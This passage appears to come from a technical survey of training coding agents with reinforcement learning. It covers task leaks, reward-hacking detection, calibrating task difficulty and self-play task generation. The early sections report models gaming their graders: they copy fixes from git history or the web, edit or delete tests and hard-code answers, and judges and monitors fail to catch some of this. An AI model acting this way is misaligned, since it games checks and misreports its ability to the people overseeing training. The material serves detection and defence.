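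The difference between 3% and 99% probably comes mostly from what was rewarded. Reading the history earned extra reward in the run without protection, while cheating earned FrogNano nothing. FrogNano's history also couldn't contain the answers to its training tasks, because a model had invented those tasks. The two teams also measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted every attempt with a command that reached past the starting commit, while Kim and colleagues counted only cases the judges confirmed.

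### Closing the leaks

Removing the history takes little effort, but it can fail without anyone noticing. Liu and colleagues let training continue when a cleanup step fails, so that a slow deletion can't stop a run. They discovered after 240 updates that one run had gone without the cleanup, and they now check that no reference to another commit remains. Cursor replaces the repository with a new one that has a single commit, and restores the full history only for scoring.

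Open network access is at least as large a leak. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the local history in 9%. With both routes closed, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5's score fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

A developer can correct an inflated benchmark score by fixing the leak and rerunning the benchmark, but a model that has learned during training to look for leaked answers needs more training to stop.

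Blocking network access can break tasks and prevent legitimate work. Nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that need the internet, so Liu and colleagues left them out. Adams and colleagues tried blocking GitHub, but their setup and grading scripts needed it to install software. Programmers also routinely read the source code of dependencies on GitHub, and some benchmark tasks require a download.

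Jain and Liu and colleagues both block the network by default but allow access to package registries. Registry access makes sense for mined tasks, although a later release may contain the fix. For planted bugs, a developer would also need to block the package under repair, because its published releases probably include the original code.

The grader's files need protection as well. R2E-Gym's containers leave the grading tests where a model can read them, and Multi-SWE's containers also expose the test patch and grading scripts. Prime Intellect hides these files while the model works and restores them for scoring. Restoring them also undoes any edits to the tests, as it did for FrogNano. But the tests still run in a container the model could change, so the company plans to move grading to a separate one.

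### Strengthening tests and reviewing attempts

Tests written by a model need to be run before anyone trusts them. Rajan had a model write tests to block known shortcuts, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the reference solution. Adding them would have made the grader reject correct solutions instead of accepting wrong ones. Asking a second model whether a test blocks a shortcut wasn't reliable either. Of 61 "yes" answers that Rajan could check by running the code, 30 were wrong.

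All the strengthened tests in *Arctic-SWE* passed the check against the reference solution. But Liu and colleagues didn't require proof that the new tests reject a particular shortcut that the old ones accepted. They added that requirement after the training comparison and have tried it on only 20 tasks. So the best evidence that the strengthened tests work is the better training result. Rajan shows that the stricter requirement is practical. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's recordings, a model wrote a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong fix fails.

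Reviewing the attempts themselves can also help catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared ways of doing this on 154 hard programming-contest problems, where agents could read and edit the visible tests. It held back up to ten more tests per problem, monitored the test files for changes, and asked models to judge each submission from the problem statement and the final code.

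The model judges were the most useful. Excluding nine problems with faulty tests, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The extra tests missed three solutions by Claude that used a shortcut and happened to pass. They also flagged honest solutions that had overlooked a single case. Watching the test files produced false alarms too, because Gemini deleted the test script in six cases where its solution was correct. The sample contained only 12 confirmed cases of misbehaviour, too few to rank the better judges.

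Results on the nine faulty problems, whose tests reject some valid answers or break the problem's own rules, suggest that rejecting correct solutions can encourage cheating. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers in four of the nine and one of the other 145. Claude Code did so in three of the nine and three of the other 145.

Judges do worse when the cheating is subtle. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 realistic transcripts that a model produced and software engineers checked. About half contained a hidden cheat. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms when it read one transcript at a time, and 63% when it could compare several. Group-relative training already produces several attempts at each task, so a developer could make this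 comparison without generating more.

Adams and colleagues warn that their judges detect only known kinds of cheating, so people also need to keep reading samples. They found that telling the model not to copy existing solutions reduced the cheating but didn't end it. Reviewing attempts shows which leaks to close, and is how Cursor discovered Composer 2.5's use of leftover files. *Avalon-M1* reports auditing its environments before training and still having to make 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

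## Matching difficulty to the model being trained

A task with sound tests and no leaks still teaches a model nothing if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. The outcome depends on the model as much as on the task, since a repair that is too hard for a small model may be trivial for a larger one. Difficulty here therefore means a particular model's solve rate $p$ at a given point in its training, where $p$ is the probability that a single attempt passes all the tests.

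### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose the model makes eight independent attempts. All eight pass with probability $p^8$, and all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$. The group is mixed, with at least one pass and one failure, in the remaining cases:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

For $p = 0.05$, about 34% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one pass and one failure. This is 1 − 0.663, where 0.663 is the chance of eight failures, and the chance of eight passes is negligible. The other 66% of groups give no learning signal. The percentages are the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so a task that is nearly always solved wastes as many attempts as one that is nearly always failed.

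| Solve rate | Mixed groups, 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 59% | 83% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | over 99% |

At a solve rate of 0.05, it takes about 24 attempts to get one mixed group of eight, with both passes and failures, compared with about eight attempts at 0.5. In 83% of the mixed groups at 0.05, only one attempt passes.

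A developer doesn't need to hit a pass rate of exactly 0.5, because at least 83% of groups of eight attempts are mixed at any rate between 0.2 and 0.8. Tasks near 0.5 do still produce larger advantages on average if training subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, as Liu and colleagues do. When a share $s$ of the attempts pass, the average size of an advantage is $2s(1-s)$, which is 0.5 when half of them pass but only 0.22 when one in eight does.

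### A reward for proposing bugs of the right difficulty

One way to get tasks in this range is to reward a model for making them. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train a single model in two roles. As the proposer, it plants a bug in a working project, and as the solver, it tries to repair the bug. (The lead author is the same as for SWE-RL, which rewarded likeness to the human patch.) The solver typically makes eight attempts at each valid bug. If a share $s$ of them succeed, the proposer's reward is

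$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug is invalid} \\ -a & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - (1+a)s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $a = 0.8$. A bug that one attempt in eight repairs earns 1 − 1.8 × 0.125 = 0.775. A bug that half the attempts repair earns 0.1, and one that seven in eight repair earns −0.575.

The proposer doesn't control $s$ directly, so it is risky to aim for the hardest solvable bugs, even though these numbers seem to favour them. The proposer makes a bug with some underlying solve rate $p$, and eight attempts give only a rough estimate of $p$. If $p$ is very low, all eight will probably fail and the proposer will get −0.8. To find the best $p$, we need to calculate the expected reward.

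Let $k$ be the number of successes. The formula $1-(1+a)k/8$ gives the right reward for every $k$ from 1 to 8, since at $k = 8$ it equals $-a$. The only exception is $k = 0$, where the formula gives 1 but the proposer actually gets $-a$, which is $1+a$ less. This happens with probability $(1-p)^8$. The average of $k/8$ is $p$, so

$$E[r] = 1 - (1+a)p - (1+a)(1-p)^8 = 1 - (1+a)\left[p + (1-p)^8\right]$$

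The expected reward is highest where the expression in square brackets is lowest. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$1 - 8(1-p)^7 = 0, \qquad p = 1 - 8^{-1/7} \approx 0.257$$

Wei and colleagues plot the expected reward and put the optimum solve rate "around 0.2" rather than at 0.257. The difference hardly matters because the curve is flat near its peak. The expected reward is 0.37 at a solve rate of 0.257 and 0.34 at 0.2, but only 0.09 at 0.5.

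The value of $a$ has no effect on the optimum. It only changes how a badly calibrated bug compares with an invalid one, which always earns −1. But the optimum depends strongly on the number of attempts. For groups of $G$ attempts, the same derivation gives $1 - G^{-1/(G-1)}$, which is 0.37 for four attempts and 0.06 for 64. Using larger groups to estimate difficulty better therefore also pushes the proposer towards much harder bugs.

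With eight attempts, the bug that earns the proposer the most reward is harder than the one that gives the most mixed groups, but 91% of groups are still mixed at its solve rate of 0.257. Wei and colleagues point out that the two roles have opposing incentives. The solver earns +1 for a repair and −1 for a failure, an average of $2s-1$ at solve rate $s$, so it does better on easy bugs, while the proposer does better on hard ones. In practice, the solve rate was a weak training signal for the proposer, which did nearly as well when rewarded for any valid bug.

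### Rewriting tasks until the model solves half

FrogNano's task generator, TaskPilot, gets no such reward. Kim and colleagues leave the generating model as it is and adjust the tasks it writes.

The generator starts from a snapshot of a real project and writes a task statement, a reference solution and hidden tests. After standard validation, the current version of the 4-billion-parameter model attempts the task several times. If the solve rate is on target, the task goes into the next training set. Otherwise, the generator can revise the task, which then goes through the same validation and attempts. This can continue for several rounds before the pipeline drops the task.

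The first four training sets targeted a solve rate of 0.5. A task that hits this target in a trial may have a different true rate. With eight trial attempts, a task with a true rate of 0.5 would show exactly four passes 27% of the time, and a task with a true rate of 0.3 would do so 14% of the time. But both rates are well inside the range where most groups contain both passes and failures, and Kim and colleagues report that very few groups in training gave no training signal.

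Often only the task statement needs to change. The model solved the narrowest-interval task in 0%, 50% or 100% of its attempts, depending on the wording. The 0% version had 1,883 characters. Adding about 500 characters raised the solve rate to 50%, mainly by specifying that points at either end of the interval count and that the interval's width is its upper end minus its lower end.

The 0% version was therefore unfair, because the solver had to guess what the tests required. A solve rate can't distinguish an unfair task from a hard one, so a generator can make an easy task look harder by leaving out a requirement. Someone still has to check what each revision changed.

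Once a set of about 300 tasks is ready, the model trains on it for 200 updates, with each task used about 21 times. The best resulting version of the model then helps calibrate the next set.

| Tasks used for training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 39.4% |
| Round 1 | 49.1% |
| Round 2 | 53.1% |
| Round 3 | 56.7% |
| Round 4 | 59.1% |
| Round 5 | 61.5% |
| About 300 real tasks from SWE-rebench | 48.0% |

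The individual steps are less certain than the overall rise. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated the same versions, they got 58.3% after the third round and 58.6% after the fourth, which would mean the fourth round barely improved the model.

The team chose the 300 real tasks by the same standard, keeping those that the model sometimes solved. Training on them gave a score of 48.0%, close to the 49.1% from the first synthetic set, so for one round it made little difference whether the tasks were real or synthetic. However, the team had to run the model on many real tasks to find 300 suitable ones, while TaskPilot could repair a task that missed the target difficulty.

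FrogNano's advantage comes from the later rounds. A second baseline used about 1,500 real tasks from SWE-rebench and Scale-SWE, as many as all five synthetic sets combined. It reached 53.4%, judging by the range Liu and colleagues quote for FrogNano's runs on real tasks. The eight-point gap could come from matching the difficulty again after every 200 updates. But Kim and colleagues don't compare TaskPilot with synthetic tasks of unadjusted difficulty, which would directly measure what the matching adds.

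Other results suggest fresh tasks may matter as much as harder ones. Between the first and last quarters of each round, the solve rate on the training tasks rose by only 3.0 to 11.7 points. If the tasks began near 50%, most were probably still producing mixed groups when the team replaced them. But these gains are averages, so they could hide some tasks the model had mastered and others it had stopped solving.

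The gain in the fifth round is especially hard to interpret because any of several changes could have caused it. A first try with the old settings gave weaker gains, so Kim and colleagues switched to a stronger generator and accepted any solve rate above zero and up to 0.5. They also doubled the length limits on attempts. The new tasks were harder for the model but had shorter statements, averaging 117 words compared with 227 in the fourth round. Bug fixes made up 41% of the tasks, down from 85% in the first round, and the rest included more new features, code reorganisation and speed improvements.

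### The same score from a fixed collection

Arctic-SWE reached 62.0% with the same base model, Qwen3.5-4B. Liu and colleagues trained the model on 3,606 existing tasks from R2E-Gym and left the statements and tests unchanged. The best version came after 43,520 training attempts, about a sixth of FrogNano's 256,000. FrogNano's total doesn't include the attempts that TaskPilot used to measure difficulty.

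| | FrogNano | Arctic-SWE on R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | about 1,500, in five new sets | 3,606, from an existing collection |
| Control of difficulty | selects and rewrites tasks before each round | drops tasks the model always solves or keeps failing |
| Harness | five tools | two tools |
| Advantage | divided by the standard deviation | not divided |
| Penalty for long solutions | from the third round | none |
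| Benchmark problems | 500 | 483 |
| Turns allowed per benchmark problem | 150 | 100 |
| Score before training | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Score after training | 61.5% | 62.0% |

The untrained model already scored eight points higher in Arctic-SWE's set-up, so FrogNano's training produced the larger gain, 22.1 points compared with 14.6. Some of FrogNano's gain may have come from the model learning to work with FrogNano's harness. In mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness closer to Arctic-SWE's, training raised the score by 12.6 points, from 43.8% to 56.4%.

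The different sets of benchmark problems don't explain much. Liu and colleagues ran FrogNano in its own harness on their 483 problems, with their restrictions on history and network access, and it scored 60.4%. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrogNano scored 37.0% and Arctic-SWE scored 38.3%. Both teams used SWE-bench Verified to choose their best version, which probably inflates both headline scores. Arctic-SWE's score also fluctuated during training, averaging 58.4% between updates 300 and 500, below its headline 62.0%.

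The training recipe is a more likely reason for Arctic-SWE's strong results on existing tasks. Before using the full collection, Liu and colleagues tested recipes on 160 tasks that the model had solved at least once in four attempts, so a working recipe should eventually get it to solve nearly all of them. With two public recipes, the solve rate rose to about 70% and then lost much of that gain, although it recovered with one of them. The final Arctic-SWE recipe reached about 96%, mainly because the team gave no reward to attempts with malformed tool calls and fixed mismatches between the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model.

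They also give a simple model of why this matters. If training turns unsolved tasks into solved ones at rate $g$ and loses solved ones at rate $d$, the share of solved tasks levels off at

$$\frac{g}{g+d}$$

Suppose that in each pass through the tasks, the model learns 6% of those it can't solve and forgets 2% of those it can. Its solve rate will level off at 6/8, or 75%, even if every task is within its ability. This plateau looks like a shortage of suitable tasks, so a developer might start generating new ones when the problem is forgetting.

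Some differences in the recipe matter more than others. Like FrogNano's, an earlier Arctic-SWE configuration divided advantages by the standard deviation and penalised long solutions, and it still reached 61.4% on the same tasks. But Snowflake also reports that length penalties caused one run to collapse from 60.0% to 20.3% within 100 updates.

The comparison does show that a 4-billion-parameter model can reach about 62% without anyone generating tasks during training. It also suggests that FrogNano's results on real tasks understate how much a model can learn from such tasks, since a different recipe worked much better with an existing collection.

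Arctic-SWE also matches difficulty to the model, with less compute, by discarding silent groups and dropping tasks that have become too easy or seem too hard. The comparison therefore can't show that matching difficulty is useless. It also doesn't test synthetic tasks against real ones, because R2E-Gym's tasks are partly synthetic. Measuring what TaskPilot adds would require training on its tasks and on R2E-Gym's with the same recipe, harness and number of attempts, which neither team has done.

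### Forgetting tasks that have become too easy

Dropping easy tasks saves attempts but carries two risks. The first is that the model passes all eight attempts by luck, and a task it hasn't mastered is dropped. A task with a solve rate of 0.8 has a $0.8^8$, or 17%, chance of being dropped this way each time it comes up, and at 0.9 the chance is 43%.

Liu and colleagues checked for this in a later run on their 7,500 curated tasks. After 350 updates, they had the 4-billion-parameter model retry 900 tasks it had finished with. Its average reward was about 0.95, so few tasks had been removed because of luck.

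The second risk turned out to be real. After 500 updates, the model's reward on the same 900 tasks had fallen to about 0.85. Its score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% after 250 updates and fell to 55.6% by update 450. The reward the team monitored during training barely moved, because it counted every dropped task as solved. Some of the loss was in the form of the model's output. It produced malformed tool calls or cut-off responses about ten times as often as before.

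A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks under the same rule kept almost all its ability on the tasks dropped from its training. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to retain a growing number of solved tasks while learning the harder ones that remain. They recommend rechecking dropped tasks in long runs. FrogNano, which is the same size as the smaller model, also forgot some tasks between rounds.

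### Using a teacher on tasks the model never solves

A task that the model never solves might be impossible or only slightly beyond the model's ability. *SWE-growth* (November 2026) uses a stronger model, the teacher, to help tell these apart.

The problem was severe in its self-play set-up, in which one model injects bugs and another, the student, repairs them. Of 63 groups, 47 contained only failures and three only passes, so 50 (79%) were silent. This was partly because each group had only four attempts. Even if every bug had a solve rate of 0.2, about 41% of groups that size would be silent. But about three-quarters of the groups contained only failures, so many bugs must also have been far too hard for the student.

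The teacher then made four attempts at each of the 47 bugs the student had never repaired. It repaired 17 of them at least once and nine of those at least twice. It never repaired the other 30, which could mean either that the bugs were very hard or that the tasks were unfair.

Training uses these results in two stages. If the student never repairs a bug but the teacher does so in at least half its attempts, the student first learns from recordings of the teacher's successful attempts by supervised fine-tuning. If the student then repairs the bug in some attempts but not all, and still does worse than the teacher, the task moves on to reinforcement learning. In a small trial on five tasks the student had always failed, 12 steps of fine-tuning were enough for it to solve three of them in some attempts but not all.

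The bug-making model earns a reward whenever its bug qualifies for either stage, so it has an incentive to make some bugs that Wei and colleagues' system discourages. That system gives the proposer a penalty of 0.8 for a bug that no attempt repairs, whereas here the same bug earns full reward if the teacher can repair it reliably.

The student model had 30 billion parameters, and the process started from 101 real issues. The SWE-growth team implemented the comparison methods in this table itself.

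| Training method | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with fine-tuning on the teacher's successes | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuning on teacher recordings, no self-play | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

The third row is the most useful comparison, because that method also had the teacher's solutions and used roughly the same resources. It trained on every mixed group and kept the original self-play reward for the bug-making model. SWE-growth's lead of 1.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.5 on Terminal-Bench therefore comes from how it selects tasks and rewards the bug-making model. The difference on SWE-Bench Pro was statistically significant across three evaluations of the trained models, but these don't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

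Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's recordings scored within a point of SWE-growth on SWE-Bench Pro, a difference within the noise. But it used over 6,500 tasks from SWE-smith and made the student slightly worse on Terminal-Bench. So self-play seems to help more with unfamiliar kinds of work than with repairing issues. The teacher scored 38.5% on SWE-Bench Pro and 42.1% on Terminal-Bench, so the student is still far behind it on command-line tasks.

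### A task can be the right difficulty and still be useless

A flawed task can also have a solve rate of 50%. Suppose the hidden page-counter test requires zero pages for an empty list, which the statement doesn't mention, and a model returns zero in half its attempts and one in the other half. The task looks ideal by the standards so far, because the solve rate is 0.5 and 99% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures. But the model only learns to guess zero, which won't help it with the next project. A weak test can also produce a 50% solve rate if half the attempts use the shortcut.

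*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards the proposer more directly for the usefulness of its tasks. The reward depends on whether training on a new task would change the model in the same direction as training on a set of trusted tasks.

The direction comes from the gradient, a list of numbers that gives how much training would raise or lower each of the model's parameters. To calculate it for a new task, the system has the model attempt the task several times and works out the update those attempts would produce. It does the same for a held-out set of validation tasks and averages the results. The proposer's reward is

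$$R = V \cdot \cos(g_{\text{task}}, g_{\text{validation}})$$

where $V$ is 1 for a valid task and 0 for an invalid one. The cosine measures how well the two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

For example, if a model had only two parameters and a validation gradient of (3, 4), a task with gradient (6, 8) would have a cosine of 1 and earn full reward. A task with gradient (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Training on this second task would change the model just as readily, but in a direction unrelated to the validation tasks. The empty-list task would probably behave like the second one.

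The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, so a task that produces a small gradient can score as high as one that produces a large gradient. Difficulty still matters indirectly, since a group with identical rewards produces no gradient to compare. Identical rewards are less common here than with a pass-or-fail reward, because the solver gets partial credit for the share of failing tests it fixes and the share of passing tests it keeps passing.

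Before tasks reach this stage, the system also tries to aim them at the model's weaknesses. Another model reads recordings of past attempts and writes short descriptions of recurring mistakes and successful strategies, which Xiao and colleagues call skills. The proposer receives one skill with each project and writes a task around it.

They compared the method with their own adaptation of Self-play SWE-RL. Both started from the same 9-billion-parameter base model, and each used 36,000 generated tasks over three rounds.

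| | Base model | Self-play SWE-RL | Socratic-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% | 47.0% | 50.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 17.2% | 20.7% | 22.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.1% | 12.4% | 14.6% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the two methods differ by two tasks there. The lead on SWE-bench Verified is larger, and it persisted when Xiao and colleagues continued to five rounds, with scores of 52.0% and 48.0%.

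The gradient reward is probably not the reason for the system's good results. Xiao and colleagues tested the system without the skills, with handwritten skills, and with a simpler way of combining the solver's rewards, but they didn't replace the gradient reward with one based on the solve rate. Removing the skills lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified to 46.2%, slightly below Self-play SWE-RL's 47.0%. That run seems to have kept the gradient reward. If so, the gradient reward without the skills did no better than Self-play SWE-RL, which rewards difficulty.

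The method also depends on the choice of validation tasks, which here came from BeyondSWE, a benchmark that includes work other than fixing bugs in a single project. If no validation task requires a skill, a training task that teaches it well may earn no reward, and the proposer will learn to stop making such tasks.

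## Models that write and solve their own tasks

Self-play SWE-RL, SWE-growth and Socratic-SWE use self-play, which means they train the model that makes the tasks along with the model that solves them. The model behind TaskPilot, by contrast, adjusted its tasks to FrogNano's solve rate but was not trained on the results. Training the task-making model means it can later make different tasks from the same starting material.

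In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) train one model both to break correct programs and to repair them. For comparison, they also train a repair model on bugs made by a frozen copy of the original model.

Freezing one role at a time can show whether both are changing. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind Arctic-SWE) did this in *SPICE*, where one model writes questions about documents as the proposer and answers them as the solver. When they froze the solver at step 200 and gave it questions from successively later proposers, its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they instead froze the proposer at step 200 and tested later solvers, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%.

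### From programming puzzles to Absolute Zero

An early version of the idea used puzzles that check their own answers. A puzzle is a function that returns true for a correct answer, like this invented one:

```python
def f(n: int):
    return -(-n // 1000) == 3 and n % 7 == 0
```

The puzzle is to find a number of entries that is divisible by seven and needs three pages at 1,000 entries per page, such as 2,002. No one has to write tests or a description, because the puzzle serves as both.

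In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) gave a model examples from a set of 155 human-written puzzles and had it write more. They filtered out trivial puzzles, including any with a whole-number answer between −10 and 100. The model then attempted each remaining puzzle 128 times. They checked the answers in Python and fine-tuned the model on up to eight correct solutions per puzzle.

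A model with 2.7 billion parameters solved 7.5% of 228 held-out puzzles within 100 attempts before fine-tuning, and 20.6% after fine-tuning on a million of its own checked solutions. Most of the improvement came from the first of two rounds, which used only 25,000 solutions. When the same model trained on puzzles and solutions from Codex, a stronger model, it reached 38.2% with checked solutions but only 21.5% with unchecked ones.

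Nothing in this method rewarded the model for writing useful puzzles. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, added that reward and trained both roles by reinforcement learning. (They are not the team behind Scale-SWE.) Each of their tasks involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. With the repaired page counter as the program, the three types of task would look like this:

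| Type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | the program and the input (21, 10) | the output | 3 |
| Abduction | the program and the output 3 | an input | any input that gives 3, such as (25, 10) |
| Induction | a short description and half of the input–output pairs | a program | any program that gives the right outputs for all the pairs, including the hidden ones |

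For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the system runs the program in Python to get the output. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing or use certain packages that could damage the system. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, since a program with random output has no single right answer. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description, and the system again runs the program to get the outputs.

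The proposer therefore can't attach a wrong answer to a deduction task. However, running a program in Python only shows what it does, which may differ from what somebody wanted it to do. The original faulty page counter returns 3 for 20 entries, so 3 would be the correct answer in a deduction task. Using Python's output as the answer avoids the problem of weak tests, but the solver never has to decide how a program ought to behave, as it must when it repairs a real bug.

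Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. For each new task, the proposer saw a few of its own earlier tasks and had to write something different. It received a higher reward for tasks the solver rarely solved, and none for tasks the solver always or never solved. Self-play SWE-RL adapts this reward for its own proposer.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average scores before and after training.

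| Base model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.4 overall, while the best comparable model trained on human problems averaged 48.6. In coding, it led by only 0.3 points, over a model trained on 12,000 curated coding problems. The models started from different variants of Qwen2.5, so differences this small don't mean much.

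Mathematics scores improved much more than coding scores, although every training task was about code. Some of the mathematics gain probably came from ability the model already had but didn't show. Qwen's instruction-tuned model of the same size, which doesn't specialise in code, scored 37.0 in mathematics without any self-play. The small gain for Llama also suggests that the results depend heavily on the base model.

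Training the proposer mattered less than showing it its earlier tasks so that it could try to avoid repeating them. In tests on the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method averaged 46.8. The average fell to 45.4 when the current model still wrote the tasks but wasn't trained to do so, and to 43.8 when the proposer didn't see its earlier tasks.

### One cycle of Self-play SWE-RL

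Self-play SWE-RL, from Wei and colleagues, uses whole software projects rather than the short, standalone programs of Absolute Zero. Each cycle begins with a container that holds a project's source code and its dependencies. The model doesn't get an issue, a list of tests or instructions for running them, and the system doesn't assume any particular programming language. The proposer and the solver get different prompts but the same tools, a command line and an editor.

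The proposer first explores the project, finds some tests that pass and works out how to run them in under 90 seconds. Depending on the prompt, it then breaks the code either by removing substantial pieces or by undoing past fixes or improvements found in the project's history. In both cases, it must also adjust the remaining code so that the project still runs.

Suppose the pagination library keeps `page_count` in `counts.py` and `page_label` in `labels.py`. The proposer finds two old commits, one that fixed the blank last page and one that stopped labels from going past the last page, and undoes both. It then submits five files:

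| File | Purpose | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| `test_script.sh` | runs the chosen tests | runs the counter and label tests |
| `test_files.txt` | lists the test files to restore before grading | lists the files with those tests |
| `test_parser.py` | turns the test output into a pass or fail for each test | reads the output of Python's test program |
| `bug_inject.diff` | breaks the code | undoes the two improvements |
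| `test_weaken.diff` | removes or loosens tests that would reveal the bug | deletes `test_exact_multiple` and `test_label_past_end` |

The system accepts the bug only if the submission meets all of these conditions:

1. The listed test files exist in the original project and include every file that the weakening patch changes.
2. The parser reliably converts the test output into a result for each test.
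3. Enough tests pass on the original code.
4. The bug changes enough code files.
5. Enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
6. The weakening patch hides at least some of those failures.
7. Every code file in the bug patch contributes to the failures.

The last condition uses a procedure that Wei and colleagues call inverse mutation testing. Ordinary mutation testing measures the quality of tests by making small changes to the code and counting how many the tests catch. The inverse version uses the tests to check that each file changed by the bug contributes to the failures. For each of these files, the system starts from the fully broken project, repairs only that file and runs the original tests. If no failing test now passes, the system rejects the bug.

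In the example, repairing only `counts.py` makes `test_exact_multiple` pass. Repairing only `labels.py` makes `test_label_past_end` pass, because the unrepaired page counter still gives the correct count of three pages for the 21 entries in that test. Both files contribute to the bug, so it is valid.

The procedure can also reject real bugs. Suppose the proposer had broken the counter so that it ignored a partly filled last page and gave two pages for 21 entries. With only `labels.py` repaired, the label would read "Page 2 of 2" instead of "Page 3 of 3", so its test would still fail. If that were the only label test, the system would treat `labels.py` as not contributing and reject the bug, even though both files are broken. The check is therefore biased towards faults that tests can detect separately and against faults that mask one another.

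To prepare the project for the solver, the system applies the bug and the weakening patch, deletes the Git history and makes a single new commit. The solver then receives a fixed message asking it to make the code pass some changes to the tests. These changes are the weakening patch in reverse:

```diff
+def test_exact_multiple():
+    assert page_count(20, 10) == 2
+
+def test_label_past_end():
+    assert page_label(21, 9, 10) == "Page 3 of 3"
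```

This is the solver's only specification of the bug. Wei and colleagues also tried having the model write ordinary issues, but these copied the tests, didn't make sense or all followed the same pattern. They blame the model's limited language ability and a reward that didn't encourage clear or varied writing.

Most pipelines in earlier sections try to hide the grading tests, but here the solver can read them, so it could write code that handles only the listed cases. Wei and colleagues didn't observe this, but they suggest keeping some tests private in future.

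When the solver finishes, the system restores the listed test files and runs the proposer's script and parser to check whether all the specified tests pass.

A failed repair can become a new task. Suppose the solver corrects the labels but tries to fix the counter by just deleting the `+ 1`. The counter then gives two pages for 21 entries, so the label test still fails. The system can leave this faulty repair in the code and have the solver start again from there, with the same tests as its specification. The result, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug, resembles a mistake a programmer might make while fixing something. It gives the solver practice at correcting code as well as writing missing pieces. Wei and colleagues stop after one such step because further failures would be more likely to duplicate existing bugs.

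### What the experiment found

Wei and colleagues started from a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They trained it for 150 steps, or about 2.5 billion tokens, on 512 GPUs. Most of the GPUs generated attempts, and 64 updated the model.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so some of what the model learned from satisfying tests must carry over to resolving written issues.

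The comparison model trained in the same containers with the same settings, but was given human-written or human-curated issues and the matching tests. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. Wei and colleagues conclude that self-generated tasks provide a richer learning signal. Self-play may also have done better because a proposer can create many different bugs in one project, while a mined environment usually comes with one issue.

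The paper estimates that evaluation noise on SWE-bench Verified gives paired comparisons a standard error of about two percentage points. The 10.4-point gain is about five times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The lead over the human-data model is less certain at any single checkpoint, but it persisted on two benchmarks, which makes it more convincing.

Training also became unstable, and the model eventually started to produce gibberish, which prevented Wei and colleagues from running it for longer. One of their main reasons for expecting self-play to lead beyond human ability is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing itself. Their experiment was too short to show whether coding self-play keeps improving in the same way.

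### Which parts of self-play helped

Wei and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time and measured the average score over all 1,231 tasks in the two benchmarks.

Training only the proposer made the model worse at resolving issues. Practice at finding tests and breaking code is evidently not enough without practice at repairing it.

Training only the solver helped, but less than full self-play did. The solver trained on a fixed set of bugs from earlier self-play runs, with duplicate, invalid and unsolvable bugs removed. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing supply of bugs in self-play and to what the model learns by making them.

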